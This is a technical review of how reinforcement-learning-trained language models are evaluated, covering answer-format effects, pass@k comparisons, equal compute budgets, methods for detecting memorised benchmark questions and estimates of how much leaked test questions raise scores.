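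For other models, the weights were public, so Hochlehnert and colleagues could run the comparison properly. Three RLVR models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.5 to 79.4% on MATH-500, while the base model scored 64.3% in the same set-up. RLVR therefore added 12 to 15 points, though Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%. The gains were much smaller for models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. Open-RS3 has a published AIME 2024 score of 46.7%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model it was trained from. Of the small models in this group, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks.

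They also found that gains on AIME 2024 often did not appear on AIME 2025, which they interpret as overfitting to the older test. One model rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. The pattern is more credible because it recurs in several models, but a rise of 7.3 points on AIME is only about two problems.

Published scores can be too low as well as too high. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated several RLVR models under matched settings. The results ranged from 15.8 points below the published figure, for Open-RS3, to 6.4 points above it, for an Nvidia model on the AMC.

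Training can also raise a score by making the model answer questions that it used to leave blank. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 1,136, while a comparable model trained with reinforcement learning gave none to 103. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 12.5% for the first and 10.0% for the second. If a benchmark gives zero for both a blank and a mistake, the second model would gain points for its extra correct guesses and lose none for its extra errors. DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer blanks than DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%, so answering more often does not explain all of its improvement.

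### How much of a gain is answer format

Developers often test a mathematics-trained model on other subjects to see whether the improvement carries over. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of such a gain comes from how the model writes its answer. Lyu generated responses from released base models and their RLVR successors, then scored each response twice. The first scoring used answer extractors copied from public code, most of which look for a LaTeX box. The second used a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer, boxed or not.

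When asked about a runner's average speed, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gave credit only to the trained model. Over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with Lyu's extractor on the same responses. The difference of 20.8 points, or 68% of the larger gain, came from the format of the answers.

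Lyu then pooled 46 such comparisons, covering four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, which fell to 4.0 when Lyu used the same extractor for both models' responses. The pooled format share was therefore 82%, with a 95% interval of 77 to 87%. Lyu added up the gains before dividing, so comparisons with large reported gains count for more. The pool includes only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%. When language models replaced Lyu's extractor on a sample of the responses, the share was 77%.

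The 82% has little bearing on gains in mathematics, because on MATH-500 and GSM8K the base and trained models both box nearly all their answers, and the extractors that read boxes show almost no format gain. It also doesn't correct any published score, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that their developers don't use them for. The measured gain depends heavily on the extractor. On the ARC-Challenge responses, it was only 1.0 point with Alibaba's extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, and with OpenAI's the score fell by 1.8 points.

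The figure may not hold for larger models either. For Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained successor, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to. One pair of models isn't enough to tell whether size or training explains the difference. A developer can run the same test on any model by scoring its stored responses with a second extractor, without further training or generation.

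### Whether RLVR adds ability or reliability

If a gain remains after all these checks, RLVR may have taught the model to solve new kinds of problem or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Pass@k with a large k is the usual way to tell these apart.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and B on 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because all 256 attempts at B now usually fail.

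In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with Qwen and Llama models. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes the model find existing solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

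Lucky guesses complicate this result, because a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would reach a pass@256 of 23% on AIME and a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME, compared with 23 of 25 and four of six for the trained model. The programming results followed the same pattern, and unit tests are much harder to pass by guessing. This evidence answers most of the objection, though the AIME sample is tiny. Tu and colleagues mention studies by others that count an answer only if its reasoning is also valid, and these often find larger gains from RLVR.

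There is also a theoretical argument that RLVR can't go beyond the base model, since a policy is never rewarded for a response it doesn't generate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training cannot reach an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. But a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so the limit in practice is the number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise describes the problems just beyond the model's reach as the ones with no correct rollout to learn from.

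Training does make some new problems solvable, however. Chen and colleagues, who ran the 20-pass experiment on MATH, followed individual problems through training. A noticeable share of those that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. The total number of solvable problems still fell, because even more were lost. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which GRPO training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and added 5.4%.

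Counts like these need a control. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a batch of 256. If we ran two batches from the same unchanged model, 46% of the time one would contain a solution and the other would not. Half of those cases would look like newly acquired ability. Comparing two batches from the base model would show how much of the 5.4% is due to chance.

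The training recipe may also determine the outcome. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after SFT on the same questions improved pass@1 but had little effect at larger k. Reinforcement learning directly from a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that the model has already seen the solutions during SFT, so it has less left to discover. Base models often catch up only beyond k = 32, so this result doesn't show whether the advantage lasts at larger k. Tu and colleagues also cite ProRL, a much longer form of training that reportedly produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not.

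In the most informative recent test, from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version, and 256 from a hybrid of the two. The hybrid generates text with the base model, but uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, which happens at about 4% of tokens.

| AIME 2022–2025 | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
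|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The first two rows agree with Yue and colleagues, since the trained model's lead disappears by k = 256. The hybrid's results complicate their interpretation. In the main run, with 16 attempts per problem, the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. At k = 256, it solved 6.1 points more than the trained model (interval 0.8 to 11.0), so the trained model's choices were compatible with a wider range of solutions than it reached alone. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, because its interval just includes zero.

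Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same gain without the trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, made accuracy much worse. A method that favours responses already likely under the base model recovered 18 to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 across three models, but brought no consistent improvement on AIME. RLVR must therefore do more than make likely responses even likelier. It seems to help by choosing the right token at particular points, which need not mean that the model has acquired new reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports a compatible finding, that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

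The evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR on fairly small base models mainly makes them solve problems more reliably, though they also become able to solve some new problems and lose the ability to solve others. The evidence is weaker for long training runs and for large models, where drawing hundreds of responses per problem takes a lot of compute.

### Equal budgets

Which model scores higher can change with the number of attempts. In the table above, the trained model's pass@1 of 19.8% is well below the base model's pass@16 of 31.0%. A paper could therefore make either model look better by giving it more attempts than the other. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which papers report pass@k for the trained model and pass@1 or pass@5 for the base model. They recommend giving both models the same number of attempts and plotting accuracy against k, with results from at least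 three seeds.

The same number of attempts may take different amounts of computation. In the main run, responses averaged 3,248 tokens before training and 6,504 after it, so the base model can make two attempts with about as many tokens as the trained model uses for one. If these averages also hold for the larger run, 256 base-model attempts use about as many tokens as 128 from the trained model. The base model then leads by 61.6% to 57.1%. With half as many tokens each, it leads by 52.5% to 51.9%, so matching tokens instead of attempts moves the crossover from about 256 base-model attempts to about 128. The limit of 8,192 tokens probably held the trained model back, since its average response was already close to it. The hybrid needs even more computation, because both models run at every token.

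These comparisons assume that someone can pick out the correct response. Without a checker, a user has to take the majority vote of the base model's 16 attempts, which scored 16.7% in the main run. A single attempt by the trained model scored 19.3% and used far fewer tokens. RLVR is therefore useful for someone who needs one answer and can't verify it, even if it adds no new ability.

For a model that uses tools, the budget must also include the number of times it may act and see the result. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines pass@(k, T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the number of rounds of interaction in each. On one group of comparison questions, a trained agent's pass@64 was 24% with no interaction and 85% with one round, and further rounds did not increase it.

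## Checking a trained model for memorised test questions

Outsiders who can't search the training data can still test the finished model for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. The simplest test needs only the model's ordinary responses. Statistical detectors measure less visible signs, such as unusually high token probabilities, and most need more access to the model.

### Completing a partial question

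A completion test gives the model the first part of a question and compares its continuation with the real ending. The MATH-500 question that Qwen2.5-7B finished word for word comes from a systematic audit by Wu and colleagues. They cut the questions of six mathematics benchmarks at 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and had each model continue the text, always choosing the most likely next token. The table gives the share of questions each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

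| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither Qwen model completed any question from the two newest tests, so general skill at predicting mathematical text can't explain the Qwen results. AIME 2025 took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. The AIME samples are small, but if Qwen2.5-Math-7B's six completions had been spread at random across the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, the chance of all six coming from 2024 would have been only 1.2%.

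The tester has to cut each question early enough that a model is unlikely to guess the rest. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed 10.0%, although neither could have trained on them. AIME questions often end with a stock request, such as finding the remainder when a number is divided by 1,000, which a model can guess. Given 40% of the text, none of the three models completed any question from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of MATH-500.

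Wu and colleagues also checked whether the model's continuation contained the correct answer. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 72.2% given the full text. On AIME 2024, it got four of the 30 questions right with either the full text or 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it got five right with the full text and none with 60%.

Llama 3.1 8B is a poor control because it answered just 1.6% of the full MATH-500 questions in this set-up, and 2.4% of the partial ones. Its instruction-tuned version is a fairer control, with 43.6% on full questions and 15.0% on partial ones. The gap between the two families is still large, but it doesn't prove that the answers leaked along with the questions, since a model that reconstructs a question can then solve it in the normal way.

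Further training can hide a base model's memorisation of test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of them, but Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba made by training that base model further, completed only 5.8%. For the 14-billion-parameter pair, the figures were 43.6% and 7.4%. Using a chat template also lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the partial questions, from 53.6% to 20.2%. If the developer has released the base model, an auditor should therefore test it without a chat template.

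### Completions without an exact copy

A model can sometimes complete a passage exactly even when its training data did not contain that exact text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They collected 50-token passages whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

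Many of these passages had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. This is a serious problem for someone trying to prove that a developer copied a particular document, but it matters less for benchmarks, because a near-duplicate of a test question is also a leak.

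Exact matching also misses questions that a model remembers only loosely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a less strict test, which samples many continuations of the same opening and scores their similarity to the real ending.

### OpenAI's probing of SWE-bench Verified

In a programming benchmark, a model may have memorised the fix as well as the question. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first noticed signs of this in its own model GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

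OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models on every SWE-bench Verified task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, its tests and the human-written fix. It had 15 turns to draw out details of the task, and could use earlier results to change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong".

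Because GPT-5 knew the fix, it could give part of it away in a question. A second judge therefore checked the strong cases for such hints, and OpenAI manually reviewed the examples that it published. These examples differ in how much they prove:

- Gemini received only a task ID. It produced a close version of the task description and the complete fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the correct line numbers.
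- GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence about a missing username. It named the right file and method and gave the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password. The hint did not mention passwords.
- Claude received an ID and a short description of the issue. It named the file and method, then quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word.

The Claude example is weaker evidence of a leaked answer than OpenAI suggests. The fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so Claude could have learned them from an older public copy of the library. In the other two cases, the models produced code that the fix added. They may have learned it from later releases of Django rather than from the benchmark's files, but either way they had seen the answer.

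OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks with strong contamination for each model, so readers can't use the results to rank the three models or tell how much of the benchmark leaked. OpenAI chose models that do not use extended reasoning, and acknowledges that they probably differ in capability. The procedure measures what a persistent prober who already has the answer can extract, which may be more than a model would recall during a normal attempt.

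OpenAI found fewer and milder cases when it applied the same procedure to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix there. This makes it less likely that the procedure produces strong cases regardless of the benchmark, though OpenAI gives no counts for SWE-bench Pro either. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of the contamination and the benchmark's faulty tests.

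### Token likelihood

Statistical detectors test for traces of memorisation too faint to appear as copied text. Their task, called membership inference, is to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training item than to a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

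The oldest approach uses the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a text. For a text of T tokens, the perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

where p_t is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. Low perplexity suggests that the model has seen the text. A variant called Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, because a memorised text should contain few surprises. Both measures can mistake ordinary, predictable text for memorised text.

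Likelihood is a natural signal for leaks in pre-training and SFT, but not in RLVR, which doesn't train the policy to imitate a text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* tested likelihood detectors on models trained with half of a test's questions in the reinforcement-learning data and the other half left out. It applied the detectors to the responses, because this stage changes the responses and not the likelihood of the question. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average AUC over four tests was 0.51 for perplexity and 0.49 for Min-K%.

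### The effect of in-context examples

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a method that uses each model as its own baseline. It measures how the probability the model assigns to one item changes when another item from the same dataset comes before it in the prompt. The added item usually raises the probability if the dataset is new to the model, because it shows what kind of text to expect. If the model trained on the dataset, the added item provides little new information and may disrupt the memorised sequence.

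For each item x, CoDeC computes

Δ(x) = average log-probability with the example − average log-probability without it

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If the example lowers the probability of 85 out of 100 items, the score is 85%. The method needs the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services do not.

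Across 13 models with public training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the model's loss and 0.785 for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, which are much easier to classify than single questions. Many of the unseen datasets were recent benchmarks and news, so part of the separation might come from the different kinds of text in the two groups.

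Two further experiments reduce that worry. Zawalski and colleagues followed OLMo 7B through its training. The scores of all the datasets started near 50%, and those of the training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, out of 477,000. When the team fine-tuned four models on datasets of their choice, the scores rose above 90% each time, including on datasets that the models had not seen before.

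The researchers treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of memorisation. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because they resemble the training data or because their items have so little in common that an example only adds noise. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. Adding labels such as "Question:" can lower the score even for training data. With 100 items and a score of 80%, sampling error alone is about ±8 points.

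A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU also got a high score on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC may therefore give similar scores to a model trained on a benchmark's official training questions, which is usually allowed, and a model trained on its test questions.

Low CoDeC scores are also hard to interpret. Among more than 40 recent models, the largest generally scored very low, which Zawalski and colleagues take as a sign that large models generalise instead of memorising. In Wu and colleagues' audit, however, the rate of exact completion of MATH-500 questions rose with model size, from 21.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.6% for Qwen3-14B-Base. The two studies cover different models, but the contrast suggests that a model can have a low CoDeC score and still have memorised test questions.

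### Narrower outputs after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses to a problem more alike, especially for problems in the training data. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO's problems and grouped its responses to each problem by their recurring steps. After training, the responses fell into at most two groups for 45% of the training problems and 22% of the unseen ones. Since responses to unseen problems also become more alike, a detector has to measure how much more alike the responses have become.

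Self-Critique, the method that *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* proposes, does this with two responses. The model first answers the question, then receives its own answer and an instruction to solve the problem in a different way. For each token of both responses, the detector computes the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next:

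H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v. The detector then measures the similarity between the two sequences of entropies and applies a penalty if the responses differ in length. High similarity suggests that the model could not depart from a line of reasoning that training had rewarded. The method needs token probabilities, but the three most likely tokens at each position are nearly enough.

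In the paper's own tests, Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Some of these tests used very few questions. The AIME 2024 test had 15 seen and 15 unseen questions, and at that size an AUC of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues propose a simpler detector, Min-kNN Distance, which needs only sampled responses. It draws several responses to the same question and measures the distance from each one to its closest neighbour, defined as the number of edits needed to turn one into the other divided by the length of the longer one. It then averages the k smallest distances. A low average means some of the responses are nearly identical.

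Over eight models, the average AUC was 0.70 for Min-kNN Distance and 0.51 for Self-Critique. For four of these models, the seen problems came from training collections and the unseen ones from other, often harder, benchmarks, so differences in difficulty may have helped Min-kNN Distance tell them apart. But it still averaged 0.68 on the other four, which were trained on logic puzzles in a controlled setting, so difficulty can't account for most of the result. Self-Critique did worse here than in its own paper, even on similar puzzles and models, which suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on details of the set-up.

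### Hidden states

An auditor who has the model's weights can also look at its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes from the text. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) replaces a key piece of information in the question with a blank and measures how far the hidden states move, then does the same with similar questions. The detector combines the size of the change, its direction relative to the change for the similar questions, and the stability of the hidden states when the blanked question is reworded. It scales these by typical values for questions known to be clean, then averages them over all layers.

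The table shows the AUC on three public models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Detector | Eurus | LIMR | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Gwak and colleagues say that LaRA consistently beats detectors based on a model's outputs, but both of the other detectors did better on Eurus. Each result comes from 30 seen and 30 unseen problems. By a standard approximation, the 95% intervals for LaRA are about 0.49 to 0.77 on Eurus, 0.69 to 0.91 on LIMR and 0.39 to 0.69 on Olmo, so only the LIMR result is clearly better than chance.

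All the unseen problems came from AIME 2026, while the seen ones came from older collections that may also have been in the pre-training data. LaRA could therefore be detecting that earlier exposure, or differences between the two sources, rather than the effects of reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation, requires the model's weights, and misses training problems whose hidden states look like those of unseen ones.

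### Interpreting a positive or negative result

A positive result is most convincing when a model can reproduce long, unpredictable parts of many test questions but not of comparable questions written after its training. Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500, where it completed 54.6% of the questions, meet this standard. They are strong evidence that the questions, or very close copies, were in its training data. They don't show at which stage of training the model saw the questions, whether the answers were included, or how much its score rose as a result. The completion rate also doesn't measure the share of answers the model recalled from memory.

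A statistical detector's result for a single question is much weaker evidence. On Eurus, Self-Critique caught 27% of the problems in the training data at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen problems. If 50 questions of a 500-question test had leaked, a detector with these rates would flag about 14 of the leaked questions and 22 or 23 of the clean ones, so most of the flagged questions would be clean.

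The same detector could still reveal that the whole test had leaked, because it would flag about 135 questions, compared with about 25 on a clean test. This requires a threshold set on clean questions of the same kind and difficulty. If only 50 questions had leaked, the detector would be expected to flag about 36 in total, which is barely outside the range expected by chance on a clean test.

A negative result from a contamination test does not show that a model is uncontaminated. The model may have trained on paraphrases from which it can't reproduce the original wording, or the leak may have occurred during reinforcement learning, where likelihood is a poor signal of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (ICLR 2026) found that later training can leave little trace of contamination, and that most detectors can then perform close to chance.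 Searching the training data gives better evidence, provided that the search covers every stage of training and looks for paraphrases as well as copies.

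## Estimating how much leaked questions raise a score

A leaked question doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. The model may have been able to answer it anyway, or may have forgotten it by the end of training. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, as contaminated but found virtually no effect on the score. It estimated much larger effects on two tests of common sense, up to 8 points on PiQA and up to 14 on HellaSwag, as Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

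Training on half of a test's questions can raise the score only modestly. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained half of the ZebraLogic questions. Spiesberger and colleagues report that the model's score rose from 18% after SFT to 28.4% after DPO, although they found no copies of the questions in the DPO data. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 32.9%, and part of that 4.5-point rise may be ordinary improvement.

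*LeakScale* (2026) defines the effect of a leak as the difference between a model's scores with and without exposure to the test questions. Outsiders can rarely observe both scores, so they have to estimate the missing one.

### Splitting the score

Let s be the share of test questions that leaked, a_leaked the model's accuracy on them, and a_clean its accuracy on the rest. Then

score = s·a_leaked + (1 − s)·a_clean

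Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions leaked, and a model answers 90% of those and 50% of the others correctly. Its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%. If the leaked questions are as hard as the others, the model would have scored 50% without the leak, so the leak added 8 points. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls the difference between the score on all questions and the score on those that didn't leak the estimated performance gain. Meta used the same measure for Llama 3.

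The estimate is too low if the search misses leaked questions. If it finds only half of them, the other half stays in the supposedly clean part and raises the accuracy there to 54.4%, so the estimated gain shrinks from 8 points to 3.6. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* concludes that many developers of prominent models underestimated the impact of contamination, probably because of such misses.

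The estimate can be too high if the leaked questions are easier than the rest, and too low if they are harder. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near-duplicates in Olmo 3's data. In the example, the simple comparison gives 8 points however hard the leaked questions are. If the model could have solved 80% of them without the leak, its score would have been 56%, and the leak added only 2 points. If it could have solved only 20%, its score would have been 44%, and the leak added 14 points.

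*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) found in simulations that dropping the leaked questions recovered the right score when the leaks were random, but not when they depended on the questions' difficulty. When leaks depend on difficulty, the analyst has to estimate how the model would have done on the leaked questions if they hadn't leaked. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests comparing groups of questions that are equally hard for a panel of reference models. Those models must predate the benchmark or have training data known to be clean.

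### Planting test questions in the training data

Researchers who train their own models can choose which questions leak. Bordt and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data, repeating them between 4 and 144 times. They held out another 10,000 questions. Each group had the same mix of benchmarks, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a difference in scores between the groups.

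A model with 774 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, correctly answered 49.2% of the held-out questions and 64.8% of those that appeared four times in its training data. More training data weakened the effect. For a model with 124 million parameters, 12 repetitions raised accuracy by 18 points at 40 tokens per parameter and made no measurable difference at 300. Adding test questions four times to the training data of a partly trained OLMo 7B raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but this gain shrank to about two points over the first 13% of the remaining training. Most recent models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a question that appeared a few times early in pre-training may well have little effect on their scores.

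Memorisation works differently when the model has to write out a solution. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data with as many as 3,162 copies of the MATH test. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as low as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies their accuracy jumped close to its maximum. Accuracy fell back to roughly zero when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as proof of memorisation, but models this small can hardly solve any MATH problems, so they could only answer from memory. A larger model might learn something more general from the same copies.

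To recite a solution, a model has to pick the right token every time. If it has a 99% chance of picking each token correctly, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Recitation is therefore sensitive to the sampling temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, so the same leak can have a large or small effect on the score depending on the temperature the developer chooses.

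### The effect of post-training

Bordt and colleagues tested their models right after pre-training, but most people use models that have also gone through SFT or reinforcement learning. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) examines whether these later stages change the effect of leaked questions.

The researchers started from four base models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They trained two versions of each on 25 billion more tokens of web text, code and worked mathematics. For the contaminated version, they scattered five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets through the first 2 billion tokens, in the same prompt format as the later evaluation. The clean version's training data had no test questions. They then post-trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, which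 included no test questions, using either SFT or GRPO for about the same number of updates.

During pre-training, the contaminated model's accuracy rose sharply when training reached the test questions, then fell back. After all 25 billion tokens, there was little or no consistent gap between the two versions. Post-training brought the gap back. It was above 2 points in every reported case except the smallest Qwen model after SFT on GSM8K, and it reached 4 points for that same model after GRPO. The programming results cover only the larger models because the smaller models' scores were too noisy. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that further pre-training had hidden the leaked information without erasing it. If so, a test of the base model can miss a leak that raises the post-trained model's score.

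To see how much of the gain was specific to the leaked test, they also tested the models on GSM-Plus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions, and calculated a contamination-gap difference:

d = (contaminated − clean on GSM8K) − (contaminated − clean on GSM-Plus)

Suppose the contaminated model scores 63% on GSM8K and the clean one 60%, while on GSM-Plus they score 41% and 40%. Then d = 3 − 1 = 2 points, the part of the gain that did not carry over to the altered questions.

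SFT widened the gap on the leaked tests but left it unchanged on GSM-Plus and on HumanEval, the unleaked programming test. GRPO widened it on both kinds of test, though less on the unleaked ones. The larger models had a higher d after SFT and a lower, even negative, one after GRPO. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as SFT extracting memorised answers while GRPO turns the leaked material into more general skill. Another possible explanation, for mathematics, is that the prompt format helped SFT bring back the memorised solutions. The SFT examples had the same format as the leaked copies, whereas GRPO used a different one with special tags for the reasoning and the answer.

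The gaps are also small for tests of this size. With GSM8K's 1,319 questions and accuracies between 30% and 70%, the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 to 3.8 points for the difference between two models. Most of the gaps would not be convincing individually, so the evidence is that they go in the same direction across models and subjects. The intervals leave out variation between training seeds, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The trend with model size is based on two sizes in each family, none above 4 billion parameters. The starting models may also have seen test questions before, since Qwen2.5 can complete many MATH-500 questions. Any earlier exposure to GSM8K would affect both versions and could make the gap look smaller.

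### Near-duplicates in Olmo 3's data

The planted questions were exact copies, but near-duplicates are probably more common in real training data. Besides the CodeForces matches described earlier, Spiesberger and colleagues found a near-duplicate in Olmo 3's data for every MBPP question. Together, the standard filters they tried caught only 10.9% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

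These figures depend on the language model that judged the matches, which wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as non-duplicates. With a hundred candidates per question, a 5% error rate would give almost every question a false match, so the second check by a stronger model is essential. For MBPP, 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, more than errors could explain. The judge also missed many true duplicates.

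To measure the effect, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of half of each benchmark's questions, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. They used the murder mysteries from MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. They made near-duplicates of these by generating new stories from the same underlying logic, sometimes changing the facts about the innocent suspect.

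| Training data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, most altered near-duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 29.8% |
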